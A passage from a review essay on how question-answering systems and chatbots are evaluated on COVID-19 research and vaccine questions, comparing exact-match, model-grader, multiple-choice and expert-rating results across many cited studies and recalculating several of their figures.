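Options help a model in less obvious ways. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options. In the same paper, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell by more than 20 percentage points when models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. In medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues in which performance fell by 39% after the same change.

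### Language models as graders

Researchers increasingly use a language model to grade answers. The model usually receives the question, the gold answer and the system's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree, which handles most differences in wording. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic grades with human ones on 1,288 answers to 161 reading questions. The correlation with human judgment was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best model grader. When the gold answer to a question about field goals was "2" and a system wrote that two field goals were made, EM and F1 were both 0, but both the model grader and the human accepted the answer.

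A model grades answers much more accurately when it has a gold answer to compare them with. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the gold answer and 0.98 with it. On science and general knowledge questions, over 80% of the errors that strong models made without a gold answer came from accepting wrong answers, which is a worse error on health questions than rejecting correct ones.

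Model graders also do well on medical answers. Philipp and colleagues had five models answer 3,800 German questions from medical exam flashcards, and ten physicians graded the answers. On the 200 questions that all ten graded, the best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict almost as well as a single physician agreed with the other nine. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.694 for the model and 0.709 for the physicians. Philipp and colleagues add that such agreement does not establish clinical safety.

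Model graders share some weaknesses of word counting, in milder form. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between a model grader and medical experts. The experts concentrated on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the model relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors of context. Ho and colleagues found close agreement on numbers (a correlation of 0.90) but not on occupations (0.35), where the model was too lenient. When a system was asked which profession two people shared, it listed five, and the grader accepted the list because it included the gold answer, "actor". A chatbot that named one effective drug and four useless ones might pass too. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether systems could exploit this by giving vague or multiple answers. They also kept only questions with a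 single correct answer, which cut their question sets by more than half, and many health questions have no single answer.

Changing guidance creates another difficulty, because a model used as a grader can rely on what it learned in training instead of the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced gold answers with wrong ones and told models to grade strictly by the answer provided. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, roughly chance, and it often rejected answers that matched the new key. If a health agency shortened its isolation period from ten days to five, a grader that had learned the ten-day figure could likewise mark a chatbot wrong for answering five, even if the key said five.

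The replacements in that experiment were random and often absurd. With plausible ones, which are closer to a revised guideline, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points depending on the question set. GPT-5, the strongest grader tested, lost much less, at most 2.8 points with random replacements and 1.3 with plausible ones. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests instead that stronger models may make the problem worse, since GPT-5.2's performance fell most when a text contradicted its memory. But applying that result to grading is an inference, whereas Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a grader.

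The evidence on whether models favor their own answers is mixed. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than models from other families did. This measure can't fully separate favoritism from leniency, since a model that graded all answers leniently would show a similar gap. Ho and colleagues found almost no favoritism, but they counted only cases in which a model accepted its own answer and all or nearly all the other graders rejected it.

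Model graders also rarely abstain. In the German study, the physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, whereas Gemini 3 Flash gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers.

Even high agreement can be misleading if the grader and the chatbot learned the same mistake. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that a grader will pass errors it doesn't recognize, and models trained on similar text tend to share the same gaps. Of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, 36 did not test the grader for bias and 13 involved no human experts. None checked whether the grader's verdicts stayed stable over time, although the correct answers to many COVID-19 questions changed.

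## Tests on COVID-19 research papers

*Transformer-Based Models for Question Answering on COVID19* (January 2021) is the most direct comparison of the two designs on COVID-19 questions. Ngai, Park and colleagues tested two extractive readers and one closed-book generator while preparing systems for the Kaggle challenge. The readers were BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, and ALBERT-base, a smaller variant with 12 million. Both were trained on SQuAD to mark answer spans in a text. The generator was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and it received the questions without any text.

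The questions came from two sets. The first was a 69-item version of Tang and colleagues' CovidQA, and for each item the readers received the relevant text from the paper that held the answer. The second, CovidGQA, has 198 general questions, such as "How can I protect myself from getting COVID-19?", with text from medical websites and answers from medical experts.

| Question set | System | EM | F1 |
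|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | ALBERT-base (reader) | 13.04 | 23.37 |
| CovidQA | BERT-large (reader) | 11.59 | 26.32 |
| CovidQA | T5-large (closed-book) | 0.00 | 5.16 |
| CovidGQA | ALBERT-base (reader) | 9.64 | 28.08 |
| CovidGQA | BERT-large (reader) | 5.08 | 29.96 |
| CovidGQA | T5-large (closed-book) | 0.00 | 5.95 |

ALBERT's score of 13.04 on CovidQA means it answered 9 of the 69 questions correctly, and BERT's 11.59 means it answered 8. They differ by only one question, and BERT has the higher F1 score, so this set can't show which reader is better.

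On CovidGQA, the percentages fit 19 right answers for ALBERT and 10 for BERT out of 197 questions, one fewer than the stated 198. The paper doesn't report how many questions both readers got right, so it's unclear how much ALBERT's lead means. If ALBERT correctly answered the ten questions BERT got right and nine more, chance is a poor explanation for the lead. If they had no right answers in common, two equally good readers would differ by this much about one time in seven.

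### Why the generator scored zero

Ngai and colleagues emphasize that T5's results "are not directly comparable" with the readers' results. They attribute its low scores to a lack of pre-training on question answering. This explanation is hard to accept because they had fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and some of the COVID-19 questions. Roberts and colleagues had found that a T5 model of this size could answer some questions from memory when its training had covered the subject.

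T5 was pre-trained on C4, a collection of web text described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019). The pages in C4 come from April 2019, about eight months before the first reported cases of COVID-19. T5 could therefore have learned about the disease only from the COVID-19 questions in its fine-tuning, which came from a very small set. BERT and ALBERT had not learned about the disease in pre-training either, but the text they were given contained the answer.

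T5's second handicap is that CovidQA repeats questions across papers. The full set has 124 question-paper pairs but only 27 different questions, and the gold answer to a repeated question usually changes with the paper. The question about asymptomatic patients, for example, has a different gold answer for each of two papers. A model that extracts answers is given the relevant paper, while T5 is given only the question and, because it always picks the most likely next token, produces the same answer every time. If no two papers shared a gold answer, even a perfectly informed model working this way could match only 27 of the 124 pairs, or 22%.

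Ngai and colleagues also tested T5 on fewer questions, because they used part of the COVID-19 questions to train it and scored it on the rest. They don't give the size of either part. If the test part was a fifth of CovidQA, or 14 questions, a model that is right 10% of the time would still score zero in 23% of such tests. CovidGQA is larger, so chance is a less likely explanation for T5's zero there. Exact match also counts a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs from the reference answer, which puts any system that words its own answers at a disadvantage.

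T5's two scores of zero are good evidence that a model trained in 2019, before the pandemic, could not answer questions about COVID-19 from memory. They provide very little evidence about whether composing an answer is less reliable than copying one, because T5 also lacked the text that the readers had.

### Copying and composing from the same text

Separating the two requires giving both kinds of system the same text. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) did this on twelve question sets, none of them about COVID-19. It turned T5 and BART each into an extractive reader and a generator that works from the same passage. The two versions of each model had essentially the same number of parameters and the same first stage of training. Six of the sets supplied training questions, and the other six tested the models on unfamiliar material.

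The table gives average F1 scores for models fine-tuned on one set at a time and on all six together.

| Model and training | Familiar sets, copying | Familiar sets, composing | Unfamiliar sets, copying | Unfamiliar sets, composing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, one set | 79.11 | 81.02 | 59.99 | 61.82 |
| T5, six sets | 79.93 | 81.16 | 62.64 | 63.68 |
| BART, one set | 77.34 | 70.24 | 59.21 | 53.51 |
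| BART, six sets | 77.55 | 78.55 | 62.68 | 60.54 |

T5 scored slightly higher when it composed answers than when it extracted them. BART scored clearly lower when it composed answers after training on one dataset, but more varied training removed most of that deficit. The largest difference in the table is BART's, at about 7 points. BERT beat closed-book T5 by 21 points of F1 on CovidQA and by 24 on CovidGQA. If composing lowered T5's scores there by 7 points, it would explain about a third of the gap. The rest is much more likely due to T5 answering without the text.

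*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* also reports that generators tended to do better when the question and passage together exceeded 600 words, which would favor them on research papers because those are long. But extractive readers did better on unfamiliar material when the comparison included other readers of roughly similar size, which would favor them on coronavirus papers, since these were unfamiliar to every model in 2020. Of the twelve datasets, BioASQ, which draws on biomedical abstracts, is the closest in subject. After training on all six sets, the best extractive reader built on T5 scored 2 points higher on BioASQ than the T5 generator, and the best one built on BART scored 7 points higher than the BART generator.

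Generating an answer also introduced an error that copying it from the passage avoids. T5's vocabulary lacks some unusual letters, so it wrote "Katy Museum" where the passage had "Katyń Museum". A generative model with the same gap could drop a symbol from a drug name or unit of measurement.

Large language models have since narrowed the difference, although exact-match scores don't show all of it. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, gave several of them passages from SQuAD 2.0 and told them to answer with an exact quotation, or with "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They compared these models with smaller ones fine-tuned for the task, the best of which was a RoBERTa reader with 124 million parameters.

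| Model | EM, answerable questions | F1, answerable questions | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa reader | 76.5 | 81.4 | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32.6 | 65.8 | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.8 | 70.0 | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 68.4 | 80.8 | 13.7% |

The largest Llama's F1 is twice its exact-match score, which suggests that it often found the right words but added others. Fischer and colleagues report that its exact-match score rose sharply when they allowed eight to ten characters of difference. The last column is more worrying for health questions, because it shows that the 8-billion-parameter model usually failed to indicate when the passage lacked the answer, although it nearly matched the reader when the passage contained it. The largest Llama beat all the small models on three of five other general question sets, on which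 none of the models had been fine-tuned.

### Readers with the right paper in front of them

A smaller T5 model did well on COVID-19 papers once it was given text. Tang and colleagues gave each system a question and the full paper that answered it, and asked which sentence held the answer. T5 had been trained on a large collection of web searches to write "true" after a question and a relevant passage, and "false" after an irrelevant one. They ran it on every sentence in the paper and ranked the sentences by the probability of "true". They compared it with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that counts the words a sentence shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

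| Method | First choice right, full question | First choice right, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| SciBERT, not trained on questions | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| BM25 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 16.1% | 5.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on web searches | 19.4% | 23.4% |
| T5, fine-tuned on web searches | 28.2% | 21.0% |

T5's score of 28.2% is 35 of 124 pairs, 11 more than BERT. This T5 had 220 million parameters, while the T5 that scored zero from memory had 770 million. The two scores measure different things, since choosing the right sentence is easier than reproducing a gold answer word for word. Still, T5 had the highest score on full questions when given the paper. When the researchers replaced the questions with keywords, BERT scored higher than T5, and the SQuAD-trained reader's score fell by about two-thirds. SQuAD contains only well-formed questions,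 which people often don't type into a search box.

Even the best method in this test ranked a wrong sentence first more than 70% of the time. Five people at the University of Waterloo, mostly from computer science, built the test in about 23 hours, and Tang and colleagues present it as a stopgap until a better set appeared.

*COVID-QA*, by Möller, Reina and colleagues, presents a much larger dataset. Fifteen volunteers, all with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, marked answers in 147 papers from CORD-19 and wrote a question for each answer. A medical doctor checked all 2,019 pairs. The researchers took a RoBERTa reader fine-tuned on SQuAD and tested it before and after further training on the new questions. They split the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

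| RoBERTa reader | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 21.84 | 49.43 |
| Then trained on COVID-QA | 25.90 | 59.53 |

The training raised F1 by 10 points but exact match by only 4, or about 82 more questions. The reader model evidently learned to find more of the right words, but its answers still seldom started and ended where the annotator's did. Gold answers average 13.9 words, compared with 3.2 in SQuAD, which makes an exact match harder.

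Möller and colleagues offer three explanations for the low scores: the questions are more complex than SQuAD's, the texts are about 40 times as long (averaging 6,118 tokens against 153), and only one person marked each answer, so a model got no credit for a different but equally good span. The single marking also means nobody knows what a human expert would score on COVID-QA, so it is unclear how far below human performance an exact-match score of 25.90 is.

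In *COVIDRead*, Saikh, Sahoo and colleagues (2021) tried to overcome the shortage of questions by generating them. Their software picked noun phrases out of abstracts in CORD-19, treated each phrase as an answer, and used a model to write a question for it. This produced over 100,000 questions. Medically trained annotators checked some of them, but the paper gives the number checked as both 18,000 and 40,000. In a sample of 1,000 questions, a quarter were incomplete or incomprehensible. The gold answer to one question, which asks for the name of the human coronavirus, is a fragment about Wuhan and 45,179 cases.

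The best reader scored 28.65 on exact match and 37.19 on F1. According to the paper, both the last round of training and the final test used its 1,000 hand-written questions. If any questions appeared in both, these scores are too high. Saikh and colleagues list the scores in the same table as the COVID-QA scores, but the questions differ, so comparing them is of little use. They also report that the systems failed on numerical answers, which many people want when they ask about incubation or risk. When the researchers added reworded versions of the test questions, F1 fell from 36.88 to 28.86.

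### When the system has to find the paper

All of these readers were given the right document, which a working service has to find. *Answering Questions on COVID-19 in Real-Time* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2020) tested covidAsk, a system that had to search for it. covidAsk computed a vector in advance for every phrase in about 37,000 abstracts. It answered a question by finding the phrases whose vectors matched it best and displaying each one within its sentence. The researchers wrote 111 test questions and counted an answer as correct if the sentence contained any gold answer.

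At best, the top sentence was correct for 36% of full questions (19 of 53) and 22% of keyword queries (13 of 58). For full questions, the first 50 sentences included a correct one up to 77% of the time. A researcher with enough patience could read 50 sentences to find an answer, but few members of the public would.

covidAsk had no workable way to abstain. Lee, Yi and colleagues tried to set a minimum score for answers, but the scores varied so much between questions that a correct top answer often had a low one. That is a warning for the remedy of discarding low-scoring spans, at least when one cutoff has to serve every question. Attempts to favor recent papers or better-known journals made the results worse on their test.

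Some of the gold answers in this set are out of date or were wrong from the start, so a high score shows only that a system agrees with what people wrote in 2020. For the query "COVID-19 vaccines", the gold answers include chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, which are malaria drugs. For "medicines or therapies for COVID-19", they include "no cure" and "no vaccine", which was fair in the spring of 2020. A chatbot that named an approved antiviral today would get no credit.

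A bad search can lead an extractive system to give an irrelevant answer, as happened in EPIC-QA, a 2020 challenge. In *IBM Submissions to EPIC-QA Open Retrieval Question Answering on COVID-19*, Iyer, Yadav and colleagues list some of their system's mistakes. When asked which vaccine candidates were being tested, the system's top result was a sentence about who was supplying diagnostic tests to health departments and medical providers. The sentence came from a real document and may well have been accurate, but it had nothing to do with vaccines. The system probably picked it because the question contained the word "tested".

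Training on COVID-19 material did not always help. Iyer and colleagues adapted one version of their reader to COVID-19 with raw text and machine-written questions, but it scored about 1.5 points lower than the general version in the preliminary round, so they submitted the general version. Adaptation mattered more for the search step. Gangi Reddy, Iyer and colleagues (2020) note in *End-to-End QA on COVID-19* that neural search, which compares vectors, performed impressively on Wikipedia but lagged behind BM25 on COVID-19. They improved neural search by training it on synthetic questions.

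The same problem affected retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models* (Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues, 2022) builds on the system of Lewis and colleagues, which was trained on Wikipedia. That system uses one model to turn questions into vectors and another to do the same for passages. Of the two, fine-tuning changes only the question model, so the passage vectors still come from a model trained on Wikipedia. The paper's version, RAG-end2end, trains both models together with the generator and recomputes the passage vectors during training.

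The researchers cut 5,000 CORD-19 papers into 250,000 passages and trained the system on machine-written questions. In some versions, it was also trained to rebuild a sentence from an abstract using only the passages it retrieved. They tested the system on 2,000 questions from COVID-QA.

| System | EM | F1 | Answer in top 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no COVID-19 training | 0.0 | 4.73 | 15.69% |
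| Original, trained on COVID-19 questions | 2.95 | 12.01 | 18.43% |
| RAG-end2end | 8.08 | 18.38 | 26.91% |
| RAG-end2end with the rebuilding exercise | 8.32 | 19.57 | 31.23% |

In the first row, a generator with a search step also scored zero on exact match, and its F1 was about the same as T5's closed-book score. A search step adds little if it rarely finds the right passage. The original system scored 28.12 on SQuAD questions when it had to search for the passage itself.

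Search was still the main limit on accuracy after all the training. The words of the gold answer appeared in the top 20 passages for only 31% of questions. If the system was right only in those cases, it matched the gold answer in about 27% of them (8.32 out of 31.23), close to the RoBERTa reader's 25.90 when given the right paper. The calculation is rough, because a short answer such as "14 days" can turn up in an irrelevant passage and a long one can be split between two passages. But it suggests that this generator did about as well as the RoBERTa reader once it had the right text.

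The rebuilding exercise also produced an error that a citation would not reveal. The original sentence gave the percentages of patients with cough, fever and malaise. The system retrieved a passage about children in a different study and wrote that 32% had difficulty breathing. That figure matched the retrieved passage but described the wrong patients.

### Newer models on the same questions

By 2025, a small language model could answer many of these questions without being given a text. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama models from 2024 on COVID-QA (which they call CovidQA). Each model answered once from memory and once with passages retrieved from CORD-19, and another language model graded the answers.

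| Model | From memory | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38% | 50% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 46% | 61% |

The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in both columns, so the 15-point difference comes from giving it the text. This comparison was not possible in the 2021 test. The small model with passages also did better than the large one without them.

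The 46% from memory isn't directly comparable with T5's zero, because COVID-QA is a different question set and a model grader accepts some answers that exact match would reject. Part of the score may also come from training data, since the papers and questions had been public for years. Even so, T5's zero doesn't show how well a current closed-book model can answer questions about COVID-19. Models with 1 and 8 billion parameters are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and today's leading chatbots can very probably answer more from memory.

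The benefit of retrieval has held up better. At 15 points, the gain was smaller than in 2021 but still large, and it appeared in both models. Retrieval doesn't always help, though. On questions about university courses, where passages from the wrong course look much like passages from the right one, it lowered the larger model's score from 40% to 26%. A collection of coronavirus papers poses a similar risk, because many studies report the same quantity for different variants and patients.

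The 2020 and 2021 scores for extractive readers come from models that few developers would now choose for a new service, but the papers remain difficult. Misrahi and colleagues found that their models generally did worse on COVID-QA than on BioASQ, and even with retrieval the larger one got 39% of the COVID-QA questions wrong. A newer epidemiology benchmark, *EpiQAL* (2026), has models select from answer options, so its exact-match scores are not comparable with these results.

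## Multiple-choice tests of chatbots on COVID-19 vaccines

Multiple-choice tests avoid the wording problems of exact match and F1, and they make it easy to test many models on many questions. Several teams have used them on COVID-19 vaccines, usually alongside other topics.

### Scores on settled facts

The earlier 85.3% average on COVID-19 vaccines comes from VaxEval, a benchmark of 1,886 questions on 14 vaccines, including 230 questions on COVID-19. Most came from questions and answers on the websites of health authorities such as the CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO), and GPT-4 wrote three wrong options for each. Another 422 came from questionnaires in published surveys. Chen and colleagues checked the answer key against the sources and revised or dropped ambiguous questions. They tested seven models in October 2024 and six newer ones in July 2025.

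| Model | Released | COVID-19 questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 89.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 87.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 71.9% |
| Average of all 13 models | | 85.3% |

Even the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered more than four in five questions correctly. In the 2021 test, closed-book T5 had to write its answers and scored zero. The formats differ too much to measure the improvement, but models can now clearly answer many questions about these vaccines from memory. The ranking of the models is less informative because, with 230 questions, a score near 85% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. The test therefore barely separates GPT-3.5 Turbo from GPT-4.5. All 13 models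 are also at least a year and a half old.

The models very probably answered from memory. Chen and colleagues used the developers' official programming interfaces for most of them and ran the open models on cloud servers. They asked each question in a new session with no documents attached. They do not state that web search was off, but a model used this way normally searches only if a developer adds that function.

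The answers may have leaked before the second round of tests. Chen (2024) posted what appears to be the same question set, *benchmark vaccine knowledge dataset*, online in November 2024, before that round began. But GPT-4o, which got the highest COVID-19 score, was tested the month before the questions were posted.

### Languages and prompts

Chen and colleagues asked each question in three ways: alone, after some example questions with answers, and with an instruction to reason step by step. These results cover all 14 vaccines.

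| Prompt | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| With examples | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| All three | 86.0% | 83.7% | 80.0% |

The differences between languages are hard to interpret because the Spanish and Chinese questions were not translations of the English ones. When the researchers translated 100 questions into all three languages and gave them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, they found no significant differences. Those are two of the strongest models, though, and weaker ones may vary more between languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.4% in English and 45.5% in Chinese. At its usual rate in each language, it would get about 76% of the COVID-19 questions right, since 62 of the 230 are in Chinese, so most of its shortfall on COVID-19 is probably a problem with Chinese. Some of the shortfall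 may also come from empty responses, which counted as errors.

Chen and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 77.8%, and suggest that the extra steps give a model more chances to overgeneralize. Their figures by language make this doubtful. Nearly all the drop was in Spanish, and in English the models did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning than with the question alone. Weighting the three languages by their number of questions gives an overall accuracy of about 83% with step-by-step reasoning, not 77.8%. The Spanish result may have a technical cause, since some models ignored the requested answer format, although a reviewer checked the answers that the script failed to read.

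### Newer chatbots, with or without a search

In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) tested four chatbots as the public uses them. In March 2026 they took 90 questions in Polish from a vaccine information site run by Poland's National Institute of Public Health and typed each one into a new chat. Gemini 3 answered 88 correctly (98%), DeepSeek-V3.2 87 (97%), Microsoft's Copilot 83 (92%) and ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3) 77 (86%).

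Only ten of the questions were about COVID-19, and all ten were about vaccines for children. The chatbots got 35 of 40 answers right on these (88%), compared with 94% on the other topics. Five errors are too few to establish that the chatbots do worse on COVID-19 questions.

Siebielec and Raciborski used the free websites without logging in and left every setting at its default. They did not record whether a chatbot searched the web before answering, and they list this lack of control among the study's limitations. Copilot probably searched at least some of the time, because it gave working links when they asked it two open questions. A chatbot could have found the quiz site by searching or absorbed it in training. The scores describe four products in one week of March 2026, and they can't be attributed to memory because the chatbots may have searched.

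### Mistakes about doses, ages and contraindications

Across all the vaccines in VaxEval, models correctly answered 93.0% of the questions on common misconceptions and 82.5% of those on dosing and recommendations. Public health bodies have repeatedly rebutted the well-known myths, while a dosing rule may depend on the product, the patient's age and earlier doses.

Chen and colleagues also examined 150 wrong answers, 50 from each of the three best models. In 74 of them (49%), the model overgeneralized, choosing a broad statement where the vaccine has a specific rule. In another 48 (32%), the model misapplied a rule: 19 on the interval between doses, 15 on contraindications (reasons not to vaccinate someone) and 14 on age. One model chose a two-dose schedule for people aged 15 or over who need three doses. Another missed that pregnancy rules out a live vaccine.

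The sample covers all 14 vaccines, so the shares may differ for COVID-19. The pregnancy example doesn't apply to the COVID-19 vaccines in common use, which contain no live coronavirus. Those vaccines do have rules on age and dose intervals, which health agencies have revised repeatedly. Chen and colleagues add that the multiple-choice format may itself encourage overgeneralizing, because a broad option can look like the safest choice.

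In the Polish test, ChatGPT and Copilot both gave wrong answers on why children should be vaccinated against COVID-19 and on whether the vaccine's mRNA causes long-term side effects. Siebielec and Raciborski suspect that the chatbots learned from misinformation on Polish websites. The questions dated from May 2025, so an answer based on newer guidance could also have counted as wrong. That might explain the first mistake but is less likely to explain the second. Copilot ran on the same generation of OpenAI model as ChatGPT, so a user who checked one against the other could get the same error twice.

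### Confidence in right and wrong answers

A wrong answer does less harm if the chatbot indicates that it is unsure. *Beyond Mankind, Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise of Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 on nine questions about COVID-19. The questions came from *Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise in the Era of COVID-19* (Claessens, Keita-Perse and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 2,487 people at an antibody-testing unit in Monaco in May and June 2020.

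Mistral Large 2 got eight of the nine right, and DeepSeek v3.1 and ChatGPT-5 got seven each. Averaging the ratings for individual questions gives this comparison:

| | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, January 2026 | 22 of 27 (81%) | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Survey respondents, 2020 | 35% | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The models were right more than twice as often as the respondents, but the models' confidence was hardly lower when they were wrong, so a user would learn almost nothing from a rating of 7 or 8 about whether to believe the answer. The respondents' confidence was 0.9 points lower when they were wrong, which makes it a somewhat better guide.

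The models' confidence ratings averaged 7.6. If that stands for a 76% chance of being right, the models were slightly underconfident on average, although the 2026 letter describes them as overconfident. The problem was that their ratings didn't separate good answers from bad ones, but this finding is based on only five errors, all on the last two questions.

The comparison with people is also uneven. The respondents answered in the first months of the pandemic. The models were told to answer as if it were spring 2020, but they had learned from years of later research. Over half the respondents worked in health care, so they were not typical of the public. The 2021 survey recorded their certainty in four steps from "doubtful" to "certain", but the letter reports it on a ten-point scale with no explanation of the conversion. The test may not be one of memory, because the models cited online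 articles. It is also unclear from the letter whether the models saw the survey's answer options.

In the survey, people's ratings of their general knowledge of COVID-19 had almost no relation to their scores, but those who got more questions right were more certain of their answers. The letter describes the survey as a classic case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who know least overrate themselves most, but the results were more mixed.

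### How much the options help

People don't usually give a chatbot a list of possible answers to choose from. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency measured how much this matters, using questions they generated from UK government guidance on public health, including immunization. They first gave the models seven options for each question, then asked 760 of the questions again without options. The models had no search tools.

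| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5 | 92% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 81% | 18% |

The small Llama scored within 11 points of GPT-4.5 with answer options but was 41 points behind without them. A multiple-choice score can therefore make a weak model look nearly as good as a strong one. Harris and colleagues say scores drop without options because the options cue the right answer, let the model eliminate wrong ones, and leave no room for it to add invented details.

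The drop somewhat overstates the loss of knowledge. A grading model checked the free answers against the guidance and could reject one for adding advice the guidance didn't contain, which can't happen when the answer is a single letter. But Harris and colleagues found that the main faults were omitting or contradicting guidance. The models did better on guidance written for the public, where o1 got 86% right without answer options. Non-specialists who could use a search engine for about two minutes per question scored 88% on the multiple-choice version.

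Newer models still do worse without the answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models in September 2026 on 2,576 medical exam questions, which were not chosen for relevance to COVID-19. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they removed the options. They did this for every question, including any that make little sense without options, so such questions may account for part of the drop. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a smaller drop on diagnosis questions, from 76.9% to 57.0%.

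Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, by remembering them or by working backwards from the options.

### No room to invent, no room to abstain

Multiple-choice tests provide almost no evidence about fabrication, because a letter from A to D can't contain a made-up study or a false dose. Chatbots can still fabricate while taking them. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* reports scores of 93% to 96% on 200 German medical questions, along with occasional plausible hallucinations and answers that were not among the options. VaxEval's script extracts the letter and ignores the rest of the response, so a model that chose the right option and justified it with an invented trial would get full marks.

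The tests also require chatbots to choose an answer. VaxEval accepts only the letters A to D, and Siebielec and Raciborski told the chatbots to choose exactly one answer. Surveys of people often include a "don't know" option. In *Knowledge deficit and fear of COVID-19 among higher education students*, 18.8% of respondents chose it when asked whether the virus survives for days in the open air.

Forced choices raise scores through lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, it scores

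k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 85.3% then corresponds to k = 80.4%, so about five points come from lucky guesses. If the model can rule out an option or two before guessing, the same score corresponds to an even lower k.

Chatbots also seem to express less doubt when they are given answer options. In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, the chatbot gave no indeterminate answers when it had options. Without them, 32.6% of its answers on how to manage a patient's condition were indeterminate and 16.2% were wrong. An indeterminate answer may be better for a patient than a confident wrong one, but a test that always supplies options doesn't measure this difference.

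A multiple-choice test can still check whether a model will abstain. For some questions, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct", so a model had to reject all the other options. This and other changes, including open questions and questions with several right answers, lowered the best model's score by 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish.

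### Ten questions in a row

An average of 85% sounds high for one question, but people often have several. If each answer has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. On average, one or two of the ten will be wrong. The same calculation with other VaxEval scores gives:

| Score used | Accuracy | Chance that ten answers are all right |
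|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, COVID-19 | 71.9% | 4% |
| All models, dosing and recommendations | 82.5% | 15% |
| All models, COVID-19 | 85.3% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 | 91.3% | 40% |
| All models, misconceptions | 93.0% | 48% |

Real errors are not independent. A model that has learned an outdated schedule may get every question about it wrong and most others right. This clustering raises the share of people who get ten right answers, but people who get one wrong answer are more likely to get several. The models did worst on the kind of question a parent would ask to work out when a child's next dose is due.

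## Expert ratings of free-text answers

Researchers ask doctors or other experts to rate a chatbot's free-text answers because a multiple-choice test can't record some faults, such as an invented study or a missing warning. The ratings depend on which faults the scale covers, and an early scale for COVID-19 answers did not cover false statements.

### A scale with no category for truth

In 2020, Oniani and Wang retrained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on 9,000 CORD-19 papers and gave it 12 questions from the Kaggle challenge. Its raw answers were very long and mostly irrelevant, so a program split each one into sentences, turned the sentences and the question into vectors, and joined the five sentences closest to the question into a single answer. The researchers compared four ways of computing the vectors and generated five answers per question with each, for a total of 240.

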